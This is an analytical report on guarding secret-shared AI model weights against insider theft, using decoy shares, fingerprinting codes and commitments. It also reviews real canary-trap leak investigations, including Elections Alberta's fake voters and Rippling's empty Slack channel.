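If a thief can recognise some of the decoys, the owner can compensate by planting more. A thief who recognises nine in ten will miss ten out of 100, and the chance of detection returns to 72%. This works only if the thief also misses a tenth of the new decoys. If all the decoys share one giveaway, such as a date on which nothing real was written, a thief who notices it can avoid them all, however many there are.

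The thief's chance of being caught also depends on how many files they need. If the 20 real files are pieces of one share, three of them aren't enough to recover the whole model. A thief who recognises nine of the ten decoys and then takes 20 of the other 21 files has a 95% chance of including the last decoy, and so is almost as likely to be caught as a thief who recognises none. Complete knowledge therefore helps the thief far more than very good guesswork, and adding more decoys makes no difference to an operator who has it.

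Pooling also helps the owner because the thieves need a well-informed insider at every host to be safe. Suppose ten hosts each store one real share and 19 decoys, and the thieves need all ten real shares. They have recruited operators at nine hosts, but their only recruit at the tenth can reach the backups and doesn't know which file the service loads. That person has a 95% chance of picking a decoy on the first attempt. The mismatch test would identify the right file, but the thief would first have to read a few bytes from the decoys, and an intact log would record those reads.

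### The server must load the real share

The strongest objection to decoy shares is that an administrator can find the real one without any statistical analysis. A host must load a share to compute with it, so something on the host has to specify which file to load. The administrator can find the file's name in the service's settings or list the files that the running program has open, and neither step opens a decoy. The administrator can also copy the share from the machine's memory after the service has loaded it.

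This is consistent with the proof that a lone decoy is indistinguishable from a real share, because the proof concerns the numbers in the files. The operator can tell decoys from real shares without looking at those numbers, and so can the people who planted the decoys, because they have the list.

*Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, by Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, the Columbia researchers who built the D3 decoy system, sorts insiders by ability. The least capable can judge a decoy only by looking at it. More capable ones check details elsewhere, for instance by looking up whether the person named in a fake document exists, and others have powerful tools or well-informed colleagues. The most capable are highly privileged insiders, who know that the system contains bait and try to analyse, avoid or disable it.

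Their answer relies on the cryptographic principle that a good cipher stays secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Similarly, an insider who knows that decoys exist should not be able to find them without a key. The researchers put a hidden code into every PDF file on a computer. They compute each decoy's code from some of the document's words and a secret key, and give real documents random codes. Nobody can tell the two kinds of code apart without the key, but a monitoring program that has it can check each file as it opens.

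In a test with 108 decoys among about 2,000 ordinary files, the monitor detected every decoy that a program loaded. It also raised alarms whenever the antivirus software scanned the disk. Bowen and colleagues planned to ignore such scans, which would leave the same kind of gap as exempting backup software.

The method suits documents better than shares. Most real documents on an office computer lie unopened most of the time, just as decoys do, so file use doesn't reveal much about which are real. At a share host, the service uses one file all day, which can reveal the real share. Bowen and colleagues also accept that a highly privileged insider may have the key, and here too they leave open the problem of administrators who control all the defences.

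The same paper describes an alternative to decoys, a monitor that detects unusual searching. It learned the habits of 34 students on their own computers. Then 14 others each spent 15 minutes on a file system they had never seen, looking for anything they could use to make money. The monitor detected all 14, with false alarms in 0.1% of the ten-second periods it checked, or about one every three hours of use. It could be a useful addition against insiders who browse, but not against an operator who opens the usual file in the usual folder, since that involves no searching.

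### Dummy reads

One reply is to make the service read the decoys as well. Each time it starts, the service would read the real share and, say, nine decoys in random order, then discard the decoys. Someone who manages only the storage would see ten similar reads and could not tell which was of the real share. The owner could no longer treat every read of a decoy as suspicious, but could still raise an alarm for reads outside the service's normal schedule.

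With shares of 800 gigabytes, the service would have to read 8 terabytes. At 10 gigabytes per second, that takes a little over 13 minutes instead of 80 seconds. The delay would probably be acceptable for a service that seldom restarts.

The administrator of the serving machine would still see which file's contents stay in memory. The hosts could also hide this by computing every answer with each of the ten files and letting the owner's software, running elsewhere, select the right result. That would require ten times as much computing, on top of the considerable overhead of secret sharing. The decoys would also need matching partners at the other hosts, since a mismatched pair produces recognisable noise.

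Even then, the owner would have gained little. The administrator could copy all ten files from memory as they passed through, without any extra reads from storage, and the thieves could test the recovered models in private. Dummy reads therefore hide the real share from storage staff, but they let the administrator copy every decoy without triggering the signal that it has been touched.

### Separate teams

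The owner could also limit who knows which files are real. Its staff could prepare the real and fake files and send them to the host without saying which is which. The host's storage team would then know no more than a warned insider, and only the few people who run the serving machine could find out which files are real. The owner could focus on watching those few.

Honeyword systems already separate knowledge in this way. The honeychecker records the real password's position, and Wang and colleagues point out that it may have different administrators and run different software from the login computer.

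Shares are harder to protect than passwords because a serving machine must identify the real share before it can do anything. A login computer never has to store which password is real, since it can send each check to the honeychecker. An owner could keep the real share's filename on a separate computer and send it at each restart, but the filename would then be on the serving machine for as long as the service ran.

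Separation also adds new insiders. If five people know where the decoys are, and each has a 2% chance of selling the list, the chance that at least one sells it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The owner can reduce this risk by having a program choose the real file's position at random and store the list where no single person can read it. At a small host, separation may be impossible because one person is responsible for storage, backups and the service.

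If a host has separate storage and serving teams, it can keep storage administrators from knowing which file holds the real share. An administrator who wants to steal it then has to guess, and with one real share among 20 files, a guess has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm, provided that somebody outside the storage team keeps the log. But this gives thieves a reason to recruit somebody from the serving team instead.

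### Hiding the real file from the system

Skillicorn, Li and Chen (2018), in *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration*, assume that the attacker can see everything the system does. They therefore propose creating many fake versions of each important document and storing nothing on the system that reveals which version is real. A user who wants the real document has to supply the missing piece of information.

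They split that information with Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, but simple addition shows the idea. Suppose there are 31 versions, numbered 0 to 30, and number 12 is real. The system stores the number 25 and the user keeps 18. These add up to 43, which wraps around at 31 to give 12. As with a single share of a weight, an attacker who finds only the 25 learns nothing about which version is real. A wrong guess at the user's number gives the name of another file.

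The files' dates could still reveal which one is real, since people edit only that version. The system therefore makes trivial changes to the fakes at random intervals whenever a user works on the document, including some after the user's last save. It also shuffles the files after every save, so the real document's name keeps changing. The user can keep using the same number because the system adjusts its own half to match.

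Skillicorn and colleagues made their fake documents by replacing words and sentences in the real one, and the example they print is gibberish to a human reader. When they compared word counts, the real document tended to stand apart from the fakes. A share owner would not have this problem, because random numbers make perfect decoys for shares.

Skillicorn and colleagues intended the fakes to make a thief either carry off every version or spend time analysing them on the spot, not to serve as traps. Thieves with access to several hosts can find the matching shares from a few bytes of each file, so large shares wouldn't slow them down much, even though 31 files of 800 gigabytes come to nearly 25 terabytes. To catch them while they compared the files, the owner would need to add an alarm for reads, kept outside the host.

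The larger problem is that while somebody is using the real version, the system holds information that identifies it, as Skillicorn and colleagues acknowledge. For a document that somebody opens twice a week, this gives an attacker a few short opportunities. But a share in a running service is in use day and night, so an attacker who can see everything the system does can identify the real share at any time.

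The proposal fits stored copies far better. A host might keep a backup in case the serving machine fails, or hold its share of an older model that nobody currently runs. The owner could store that share among 30 decoys and keep the user's half of the secret until the host needed the file. Until then, even the host's chief administrator would have to guess, with a 30 in 31 chance of picking a decoy. For an older model, this could protect the only copy at the host. Hiding a backup of the current model would protect less, because the same administrator can take the share from the running service instead.

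## How have canary traps performed in past leak investigations?

In theory, an insider who knows which files are real can avoid every decoy. Past leak investigations give some idea of how careful leakers are in practice. None of the best-known cases involves model weights, but in most of them someone planted false or slightly altered material and later found it where it should not have been.

### Alberta's voter list

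Elections Alberta, which runs elections in the Canadian province, gives copies of its voter list to political parties, candidates and members of the legislature. The list contains the names, addresses and phone numbers of about 2.9 million people. To trace leaks, the agency adds invented voters to each copy. In April 2026, the copies contained 2,587 fake names in total.

The first warning came from a person who knew nothing about the fake names. In late March, somebody used a throwaway email address to volunteer for the Centurion Project, a group campaigning for Alberta to leave Canada. The volunteer found that the group's app could search what looked like the whole voter list, which the group had no right to hold, and told a journalist. Gerson, in *Elections Alberta's massive failure could have put people in danger*, describes checking the story and emailing the agency on 31 March. An investigator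 phoned her the next day. On 10 April the election commissioner, Paula Hale, replied that the evidence was "compelling" but did not prove that the group had obtained its data illegally, so she could not investigate.

A second tip, an anonymous voicemail on 21 April, got the same response. The agency blames a change in the law. It now needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that somebody has committed an offence before it can start an investigation, according to Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026). Its chief had warned legislators in 2025 that under this rule the commissioner would have to be satisfied that a breach had occurred before she could question anyone or collect records. The government disputes that its law caused the delay.

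Gerson argues that the fake names should have made the complaint very easy to check, since anyone could have joined as a volunteer and run a few searches. The agency's later search supports her argument, as it found 87 of its 2,587 fake names in the database. If the same 87 were there in March, searching for 100 of the fake names at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one. For a month, however, the agency believed the law did not permit it to check.

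On 24 April, a member of the agency's staff sent an investigator a video showing how to use the app, and this changed the agency's mind. The addresses in the video were listed with electoral divisions and polling subdivisions that matched the agency's own records. The fullest account of what followed is a Globe and Mail report of 11 May by Tait and Scace (2026), *Separatist leader accused of misusing Alberta electors list refuses to co-operate*. On 29 April, the agency's director of technology, Abdullah Bin Naeem, compiled the fake names and built a tool to look for them. According to the affidavit Tait and Scace obtained, the 87 names the tool found matched the copy the agency had given to the Republican Party of Alberta, a small party that also supports independence.

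A single fake name might also have belonged to a real person, but it is not believable that 87 fake names from the same copy all did. The investigator who watched the video had thought that the group might have combined several lists. If it had, fake names from several copies should have appeared together, just as the marks of several share hosts would appear together in pooled weights.

The fake names were also sparse, at about one in every 33,000 entries, but that was plenty to trace a leak of the whole list. A thief who took 100,000 entries at random would have picked up three fake names on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. With 5,000 entries, the chance of at least one would have been about 14%. Alberta had 87 electoral districts at its last general election, so one guess is that the agency put one invented voter in each, which would make a leaked list of any single district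 traceable.

The match identified a copy and the party that had lawfully received it in 2025, but not who passed the copy on. Global News reports that the agency's lawyer told the court on 30 April that he didn't know whether a party representative had handed the list over or somebody had picked it up from a desk. The party denies any wrongdoing, and its leader says he gave access only to contractors, as the law allows. David Parker, who leads the Centurion Project, said he had paid an outside supplier $45,000 for the data, but Global News reports that he refused to name the supplier.

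The court granted an injunction that morning and the database went offline. By then the group had been sharing the list for at least a month. Global News' *Scope of how many people accessed leaked voter list may be incomplete* reports that the agency sent letters to 566 people whom the group had named as users, 21 of whom had full copies. The true number may be higher, because one of two reporters who had opened the database never received a letter, which suggested that the group had left people out.

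The agency has since also started checking petitions for the fake names in the leaked copy. An invented voter can't sign a petition, so if one of those names appears, somebody may have copied names from the list.

Seven months later, nobody has publicly explained how the list got from the party to the group. Alberta RCMP (2026) confirmed on 7 May that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, had taken charge of the criminal investigation. This and other investigations were still under way on 1 December (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority*). As of June, a proposed class action was waiting for a judge to certify it (Farrell, 2026, *Lawsuit filed over voter privacy breach affecting almost three million Albertans*).

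The government has mainly responded by giving out less data. In September it temporarily replaced the names in parties' copies with a count of voters in each area. A bill introduced in November allows the full list only to parties that hold a seat or run candidates in more than half the districts, and that pay a $100,000 deposit. It also raises the maximum fine for misuse from $100,000 to $1 million. The bill has become law, although some provisions will take effect later (Calgary Dispatch, *Alberta’s voter privacy and fatality inquiries bill gets royal assent*, 2026). The agency had asked for an easier route to opening investigations, and wrote in its annual report that higher penalties "will not be a deterrent" without one.

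### A chat channel with nothing in it

The Alberta trap was in the data for months before anybody suspected a leak, whereas Rippling, a payroll and personnel software company, built its trap for one suspect. In March 2025, Rippling sued a rival, Deel, for allegedly paying a Rippling employee in Dublin to spy.

According to Rippling's complaint, the company became suspicious when a journalist asking about a story quoted its internal messages on Slack, an office chat service. Rippling checked its Slack logs and found that one employee, Keith O'Brien, had repeatedly searched for the name of Deel, a competitor that had little to do with his job. The searches were odd, but he might only have been curious.

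So Rippling created a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and left it empty. Its top lawyer then wrote to two senior Deel executives and an outside lawyer for Deel, implying that the channel contained messages embarrassing to Deel. O'Brien had never searched for the channel before, but the logs showed that he looked for it within hours of the letter.

Nothing surfaced in public in this case. The evidence was a touch signal in a log that O'Brien could not edit. It showed what he was doing and suggested that one of the letter's recipients had passed along the channel's name, since hardly anybody else had a reason to know it. A mark in a stolen file can't reveal this kind of connection between the thief and a customer.

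O'Brien said in a sworn statement in April 2025 that he had spied for Deel in return for money. Deel denies the claims, and alleged in its counterclaims that Rippling had pressured O'Brien into telling a false story and that he was really a whistleblower. The case has not reached a verdict. *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Charles Breyer refused to block O'Brien's testimony, although O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests. The judge also stood by his February ruling that the racketeering and trade secret claims could go ahead, and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration.

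The bait helped Rippling go from a pattern of suspicious searches to a specific accusation within days, so it has already worked as an investigative tool, whatever the court decides.

### Three false stories for one reader

Coleen Rooney, who is married to the footballer Wayne Rooney, did much the same without a lawyer. Stories from her private Instagram account kept appearing in the Sun, a British tabloid. In January 2019 she complained publicly that one of her followers was passing on or selling her posts, but the leaks continued.

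Rooney came to suspect the account of Rebekah Vardy, another footballer's wife. She changed her settings so that only this account could see her temporary posts, known as stories, and over several months she posted some false ones. One was about travelling to Mexico for a treatment to choose a baby's sex, another about returning to television, and the last about a flooded basement. The Sun ran articles on all three. Instagram also shows users which accounts have viewed a story, so Rooney had a record of the views as well as the articles.

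Rooney announced the result in October 2019, and Vardy sued her for libel. In *Vardy v Rooney* (2022), Mrs Justice Steyn found that the accusation was substantially true. The judge thought that Vardy's agent, Caroline Watt, had probably dealt with the newspaper directly, but that Vardy knew about this, approved of it and took part. The court ordered Vardy to pay 90% of Rooney's legal costs.

Besides the trap, the judge considered messages between Vardy and her agent, Watt, and drew conclusions from evidence that had gone missing. Watt's phone, for instance, had ended up in the North Sea, and the judge doubted that this was an accident.

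Rooney had cut her audience to one account, so she did not need to write different versions of each false story. The weakness of this method is that she had to guess which account was leaking. If she had guessed wrong, the Sun would have printed nothing and she would have had to start again with somebody else.

### Tesla's many explanations

It is far from clear that Tesla caught anyone with a canary trap, though the company is a popular example of one that worked. In 2008 the gossip site Valleywag published a letter from a Tesla insider saying the company had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later, an employee apologised for writing it.

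Many years after the investigation, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the company had sent everyone what looked like the same email, but with either one or two spaces after each sentence. If one space stands for 0 and two for 1, the spaces form a binary number that identifies the recipient. The Intercept points out that nine sentences would have been enough, since they allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns and Tesla then had fewer than 400 employees.

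There are at least two other explanations. In a 2015 biography of Musk, Ashlee Vance wrote that Musk had retyped the published letter, printed it, and searched the printer logs for a job of about the same size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators had taken fingerprints from a printout left near a copier, but neither explained whose fingerprints the investigators had for comparison.

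Musk's version also has a gap. The employee wrote the letter, so the pattern of spaces in the company's emails couldn't have marked it. The trap could have worked only if the employee also leaked one of the coded emails. That may have happened, but it isn't in any account. The case is too uncertain to count as a success or a failure for canary traps.

A second attempt by Musk clearly failed. Gawker reported in 2009 that he had sent each employee a slightly different email, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others, and expected somebody to leak it. This was a better mark than spaces, which disappear when a leaker retypes the text. But Tesla's top lawyer, who apparently didn't know about the plan, forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could then compare it with theirs and see the differences, or leak the lawyer's copy, which wouldn't identify them because everybody had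 it.

The mathematical codes described earlier assume that a few recipients secretly compare their copies, and they don't cover a colleague who sends everyone the same copy. For marked shares, the equivalent mistake would be a backup or repair procedure that copied one host's share to another host. An owner could avoid this by telling the people who run such procedures about the marks, but then more people would know about them.

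### A phone book and song lyrics

In two American cases the trap worked perfectly and its owner still lost in court.

Rural Telephone Service, a small phone company in Kansas, put some invented entries in its directory to detect copying. Feist Publications, which was making a larger directory covering eleven phone companies' areas, asked all eleven for permission to use their listings. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway. Feist dropped several thousand that were outside its directory's area and hired staff to check the remaining 4,935, often adding a street address. Even so, 1,309 of the 46,878 entries in the finished directory were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented.

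Feist was the only suspect from the start, and the four fake entries made the copying hard to deny. Rural won in the lower courts, but in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the US Supreme Court ruled that a plain alphabetical list of names and numbers was not original enough for copyright, so Feist had been free to copy it.

Feist's staff checked thousands of listings before publication but missed some of the fake people Rural had planted. The judgment doesn't give the total number planted, so the staff may have caught others.

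Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, began to suspect in 2016 that Google was copying its lyrics, because Google displayed the same text for the song "Panda". The rapper had supplied those lyrics to Genius himself, and they were hard to make out by ear. To test the suspicion, Genius mixed straight and curly apostrophes in some of its lyrics so that, read as dots and dashes, they spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Readers would hardly notice the difference, but it would survive if a computer copied the text.

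The pattern appeared in Google's search results, and Genius said it had found more than 100 examples. Google replied that it bought its lyrics from other companies, and in 2019 Genius sued both Google and one of those companies, LyricFind. The pattern showed that the text had come from Genius at some point, but not who had taken it.

The courts dismissed the case without deciding that. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, which belonged to songwriters and publishers. It sued mainly for breach of its website's terms of use, and the trial court held that this was really a copyright claim. An appeals court agreed in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

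An owner of model weights would presumably have a stronger legal claim against hosts who had signed a contract to keep their shares secret. But in both cases the owner had already published the material, and the copier made no effort to disguise what it took. Replacing the apostrophes in the lyrics with ordinary ones would have removed Genius's pattern in seconds.

### An arrest without a trap

Investigators can identify a leaker from ordinary records, without a canary trap. They did so in 2017, after Reality Winner, an employee of a US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to the Intercept.

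The investigation of Reality Winner began when the Intercept showed the government a copy of the leaked report to check that it was genuine. Hackett (2017), in *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner*, reports that officials saw creases in the pages, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An internal audit found that six people had printed it. Investigators checked their computers and found that Winner had been in email contact with the Intercept. According to the FBI, she admitted the leak when agents questioned her at home. The following year she pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

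The pages Winner leaked carried tiny yellow dots, which most colour laser printers add in a hidden pattern to everything they print, so they were not a trap set for her. When the Intercept published scans of the report, outside experts used the dots to work out the printer's serial number and the print date, 9 May 2017. The FBI did not mention the dots in its court filing, and probably did not need them because of the audit.

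The audit worked because few people had a reason to print that report. A log of real use can be as good as a decoy when the real item is rarely accessed. This might apply to a host's stored backup of its share, which few people should ever open, but not to the copy in daily use.

Winner's case also shows how useful a short list of suspects is to investigators. They used the print log to narrow the suspects to Winner and five innocent people, then used email records to clear the five. If 600 people had printed the report, several might have been in touch with a journalist for unrelated reasons.

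### When the traps worked

In each successful case the thieves, or someone they supplied, showed the material to outsiders or acted on it. Feist sold its directory in print, the Sun ran its articles for millions of readers, and anyone could look up a song's lyrics on Google. The Centurion Project wanted as many volunteers as possible, so it gave its app to people it didn't know, including the one who reported it. If a few organisers had kept the list on a laptop and quietly used it to choose which doors to knock on, the 87 fake names in it would have been useless to the agency.

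Rippling's case is the exception, because Deel did not publish anything. Rippling got its evidence when O'Brien searched for the bait on a system that Rippling controlled. The trap worked because the alleged spying was still going on, so there was someone to respond to new bait. An insider who copies a share once and then stops has no reason to respond.

A short list of suspects also helped. Rooney and Rippling each had one main suspect before they set the trap, and Rural had one competitor that had asked for its listings and then used them without permission. Alberta's agency had given its list to many recipients, but it had marked every copy in advance, so it did not have to guess. Alberta's case is closer to what the owner of a secret-shared model would do, but the investigation there also stalled for the longest afterwards, because a party's copy can pass through many hands.

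The leakers also seem not to have expected a trap, or not to have cared. Whoever passed on Alberta's list could have compared it with another party's copy and deleted every voter who appeared in only one. This would have removed most of the fake names, along with a few real ones, in an afternoon, but apparently nobody did it. By contrast, Tesla's employees learned about the altered emails in 2009 before the trap had caught anyone, which immediately made it useless.

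The leaks continued even after Rooney publicly accused an unnamed follower of leaking, which fits the earlier experiments with general warnings.

In these cases, the owners nearly always suspected a leak before they checked the trap. Tips from the public raised the suspicion in Alberta, and a journalist's questions did so at Rippling. Rooney had read her own posts in a newspaper, and Genius had noticed an unlikely resemblance. The trap then confirmed the suspicion or identified a source. These cases are therefore good evidence that planted material can help trace a known leak, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal an unknown one. The Dragos study of baited prompts is a better precedent for revealing unknown leaks, because the fake keys gave the first sign of the breaches.

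Insiders who pooled their shares in private would give the owner none of these hints, such as a newspaper article or someone coming forward out of guilt, unless one of them talked.

### Why the cases give no success rate

Excluding Tesla's in 2008, five of the six traps described here produced the match or reaction their owners were looking for. This 83% rate is almost useless for estimating the chance that the next trap will work.

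Publicly known cases probably overrepresent traps that worked. Alberta's trap became public because the agency needed an injunction and had to explain its evidence to a judge. Rippling described its trap in a lawsuit, and Rooney announced hers publicly. Someone whose trap catches nobody has no reason to mention it and a good reason not to, since they may want to use it again. Musk's failed trap in 2009 is on record only because a gossip site heard about it.

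Suppose organisations set traps for 1,000 leakers and the traps catch 10% of them. Half of the successes become public, but only 1% of the failures do. The public then hears about 50 successes and nine failures, and the traps appear to work 85% of the time. In general, if *p* is the true success rate, and *a* and *b* are the chances that a success and a failure become public, the published success rate is

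*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the traps actually caught half of the leakers, the published rate would be 98%. A fivefold difference in how well the traps work would therefore change the published rate by only 13 percentage points, which is too little to detect from a handful of famous cases. The figures for *a* and *b* are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Some successes also go unreported. An employer who catches a leaker may prefer a quiet resignation to a trial that would reveal to other staff how the trap works. These missing cases lower the published success rate, but there is no way to tell by how much.

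Public accounts of the method may also be wrong. The Intercept suggests that Musk's story about spaces may have been a cover for some other technique. An investigator who found a leaker through an informant, or by reading private messages, might well prefer people to believe that a marked email exposed the leaker, so that the leaker's colleagues worry about spaces instead of the informant.

Even a complete register of every trap wouldn't show why some were never triggered. For example, Elections Alberta still has fake names in the copies it gave to other parties and candidates. If none of those names has turned up, the recipients may have kept their lists safe, or somebody may be using a stolen copy where the agency can't see it.

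## What does a match prove, and against whom?

Suppose the owner gets hold of a stolen model, runs the correlation test and finds the mark of a host called Northgate, with a score of 100. Accusing Northgate of the theft would combine four separate claims: that the model is stolen, that it came from Northgate's copy of the share, that the copy left through Northgate, and that a particular person there took it.

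The match is strong evidence that the model is stolen, because it shows that the weights come from the owner's model, and nobody is allowed to pool the shares. It is also strong evidence that the thieves used Northgate's copy, because an uninvolved host would almost never score so high.

To show that the copy left through Northgate, the owner needs transfer records and network logs that rule out the other places it has been, such as the machine that made the shares and any company that stores backups. To show who took it, the owner needs evidence about a person, such as login records, messages, payments or a confession. Alberta's election agency traced a list to one party's copy, but Culture Alberta reports that the agency's lawyer could not rule out that somebody had picked the list up from a desk.

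How much the owner has to prove depends on what it wants to do. If Northgate's contract makes it liable for any share that leaves its systems, the owner doesn't need to name a thief, but an employer who wants to dismiss someone has to show that this person took the share.

### Five administrators

Suppose five administrators at Northgate can read the marked share, and the owner has no reason to suspect one more than another. All five would have copied the same file, so the probability of a match, *q*, is the same whoever did it. For one of them, Ana, Bayes' rule gives

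P(Ana took it | match) = (1/5 × *q*) / (5 × 1/5 × *q*) = 1/5.

A longer pattern or a higher score makes no difference, because *q* cancels.

Now suppose the storage log contains an 800-gigabyte copy under Ana's account and nothing similar for the other four. Say a thief leaves such a record 90% of the time, and an innocent administrator leaves one 10% of the time through ordinary work. Ana's record is nine times as likely if she is the thief as if she is innocent, and each colleague's lack of one is nine times as likely if that colleague is innocent. She is therefore 81 times as likely to be the thief as any one of them, and the chance that the thief used her account is 81/(81 + 4), or about 95%.

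If there is also a 20% chance that the thief was an outsider using one of the five accounts, the chance that Ana did it falls to 76%. That might be enough in a civil court, where a claim must be more likely true than not, but it is far too low for a criminal conviction.

The owner can learn more from a match by replacing the shares and marks every month. A match with the March marks means the thieves copied the March version. If Northgate deletes old versions promptly and two of the five administrators started in April, only three suspects remain.

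### Three ways to blame the wrong party

An intruder who logs in with Ana's password copies the same marked file that Ana would have copied, and the log records her name. The owner can look for a login from an unfamiliar address, or one made while door records show Ana was elsewhere.

Software may also have used the account. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a US case about a former employee who kept running AI agents that a restraining order barred him from using. The judge rejected his attempt to distinguish the agents' conduct from his. But he chose to keep them running, so the ruling offers little guidance for a case where an intruder hijacks an administrator's agent.

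Thieves can also take a share from a host where they have no accomplice. Suppose Northgate and another host, Redwell, store differently marked replicas of the same share. An administrator at Redwell finds a misplaced backup of Northgate's file and pools that instead of Redwell's own. The recovered weights then contain Northgate's marks and none of Redwell's. Collusion-resistant codes don't prevent this, because they protect an innocent host only if the thieves never had its copy. The owner can make the swap harder by drawing fresh random numbers for each pair of hosts, since Northgate's file would then be useless without its partner's.

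The owner is in the best position to frame a host because it has the original weights and the list of marks. It can add Northgate's marks to the original, put the result on a rented server and claim to have found a stolen copy. Goyal and colleagues make the same point about ordinary secret sharing, where the dealer knows every share and can fabricate evidence against an honest server. A company might do this to avoid blame for a leak from its own offices, or one of its employees might do it to cover up a theft.

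If a genuine stolen copy turns up, the owner can frame a host without forging a copy. Suppose a model leaks from another pair of hosts, with noise ten times as large as the marks. The owner could compare the leaked copy with the original at a million positions, then write down a pattern for Northgate with the same signs as the differences. This invented pattern would score about 800, eight times as high as a genuine mark. Northgate couldn't disprove it, because its share is equally consistent with every possible mark.

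*An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) describes a less obvious version of this fraud. An innocent recipient's score in a Tardos code normally stays around zero, because the recipient's bits match the stolen copy mainly at positions where matches are common and add few points. If the owner redraws a position's secret probability, a match there adds 2.16 points on average and a mismatch subtracts the same amount.

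After one common type of collusion, an innocent recipient's bits agree with the stolen copy at three-quarters of the positions. Each redraw therefore adds about

2.16 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1.08 points.

With 1,000 positions and three colluders, a real colluder scores about 212. The owner can raise an innocent recipient's score to that level by redrawing the probabilities at about 200 positions. A judge inspecting the new probabilities would see nothing wrong, because they follow the same distribution as the old ones.

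The chance of framing can matter far more than the chance of coincidence. The correlation test might falsely match a given uninvolved host about one time in a trillion. But if one match in 1,000 results from framing, the chance that a match implicates the wrong host is at least one in 1,000, however long the pattern is.

### Committing to the marks in advance

If an owner publishes a cryptographic commitment before it sends out any shares, it can later show that it didn't change the marks. To make the commitment, the owner puts the list of marks, the original weights at the marked positions, the scoring rule and the accusation threshold into one file, and adds a long random number so that nobody can test guesses about the contents. It then computes the file's hash, a short string that depends on every byte, and publishes the hash with a date that others can verify. Nobody can feasibly find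 a different file with the same hash. After a match, the owner gives the file to a judge, who recomputes the hash and reruns the test.

A dishonest owner could publish two commitments, with Northgate's and Redwell's names swapped in the second, and later open whichever one it prefers. All commitments should therefore go in one public register, where a second commitment for the same deployment would stand out. Charpentier and colleagues use a write-once directory, which anyone can read and nobody can alter.

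A commitment is much less useful when the owner tests a suspect model by asking it secret questions. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues made false claims against image classifiers, using slightly altered pictures that mislead many such models in the same way. These pictures work on models the accuser has never seen, so the accuser can prepare and timestamp them before the accused model exists. At a realistic threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six ownership tests in the study. The falsely accused models included Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same attack against a registry run by a trusted third party.

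As a remedy, Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models, run the test on them too, and reject the claim if they also appear to be stolen. For a language model, the judge could put the owner's secret questions to several unrelated models.

Marks in the weights avoid this attack, because the judge compares numbers instead of answers. But the owner knows every mark, so it can still forge a copy by adding Northgate's marks to the original weights at any time. The forgery will match a list that the owner committed to years earlier.

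### Giving the list to somebody else

The owner could prevent such a forgery by letting an outside auditor choose the marks. The owner would send the unmarked second shares to the auditor, which would add the marks and pass the files on to the hosts. The auditor never sees the first shares, so it can't recover the model, and the owner doesn't learn the marks. If a stolen model turns up, the owner subtracts the original weights from it and sends the auditor only the difference, which is all the test requires. The difference contains the marks, so the auditor would have to issue new ones after every match.

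The hosts now have to trust the auditor not to lie about the result or collude with the owner. The auditor is also one more organisation for thieves to recruit, since anyone with its files needs only the first shares. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) spreads this trust more widely. In its schemes, a minimum number of parties must cooperate to trace a leak, and anyone can verify the result. The schemes address coalitions too small to rebuild the secret, but an owner could use the same idea by splitting the list of marks among five auditors, any three of whom could run the test.

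### A copy that the owner never sees

Asymmetric fingerprinting, an idea Charpentier and colleagues credit to the cryptographer Birgit Pfitzmann, removes the need to trust an auditor with the marks. The distributor and the recipient make the recipient's copy together, so that the distributor never sees the finished version. If the distributor can later produce enough of the recipient's secret mark, it must have found the recipient's copy.

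Suppose the unmarked share at some position is 93 and Northgate has chosen 1 as its secret bit. Northgate encrypts the bit with a scheme that lets others calculate with encrypted numbers. The owner computes 93 + 1 × bit without decrypting the bit and sends back the encrypted result, which Northgate decrypts to get 94. The owner doesn't know whether Northgate has 93 or 94. Northgate knows its bit, but not whether the owner's pattern adds or subtracts at that position, so it can't remove the mark.

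A Tardos code needs an extra step, because each bit must be 1 with a secret probability. In Charpentier and colleagues' scheme, if the probability is 0.1, the owner might offer 100 encrypted cards, 10 with a 1 and 90 with a 0. Northgate picks one without seeing the others, and the owner doesn't see which one it picked. The cards are the same for every host and stay in the write-once directory, so the owner can't redraw the probabilities later.

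The owner also learns some of each host's bits, but the hosts don't know which ones. After a theft, the owner uses these bits to give a judge a short list of suspects, and the judge makes the final decision using the bits the owner hasn't seen. If those unseen bits were fair coin flips, the owner would have less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of guessing 100 of them correctly.

With this method, a match is also good evidence that the copy left through Northgate, because the owner never had that copy. The match still doesn't show whether an administrator or an intruder took the copy.

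The method would require a lot of storage for a large model, because the owner would have to encrypt the whole share. Encrypting only the marked numbers would show Northgate which ones they are. At 512 bytes per encrypted number, a share of 100 billion numbers would take up 51 terabytes instead of 800 gigabytes, although packing many numbers together would reduce this.

Goyal and colleagues use a similar principle in traceable secret sharing. The dealer doesn't know part of each server's share and gets only a scrambled version of it that is practically impossible to reverse. If the dealer can produce the original, a judge can conclude that the server leaked it. But the servers can't run the usual calculations on shares in this form. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) also prevents a dishonest dealer from framing honest parties, and lets anyone check the shares against a public record.

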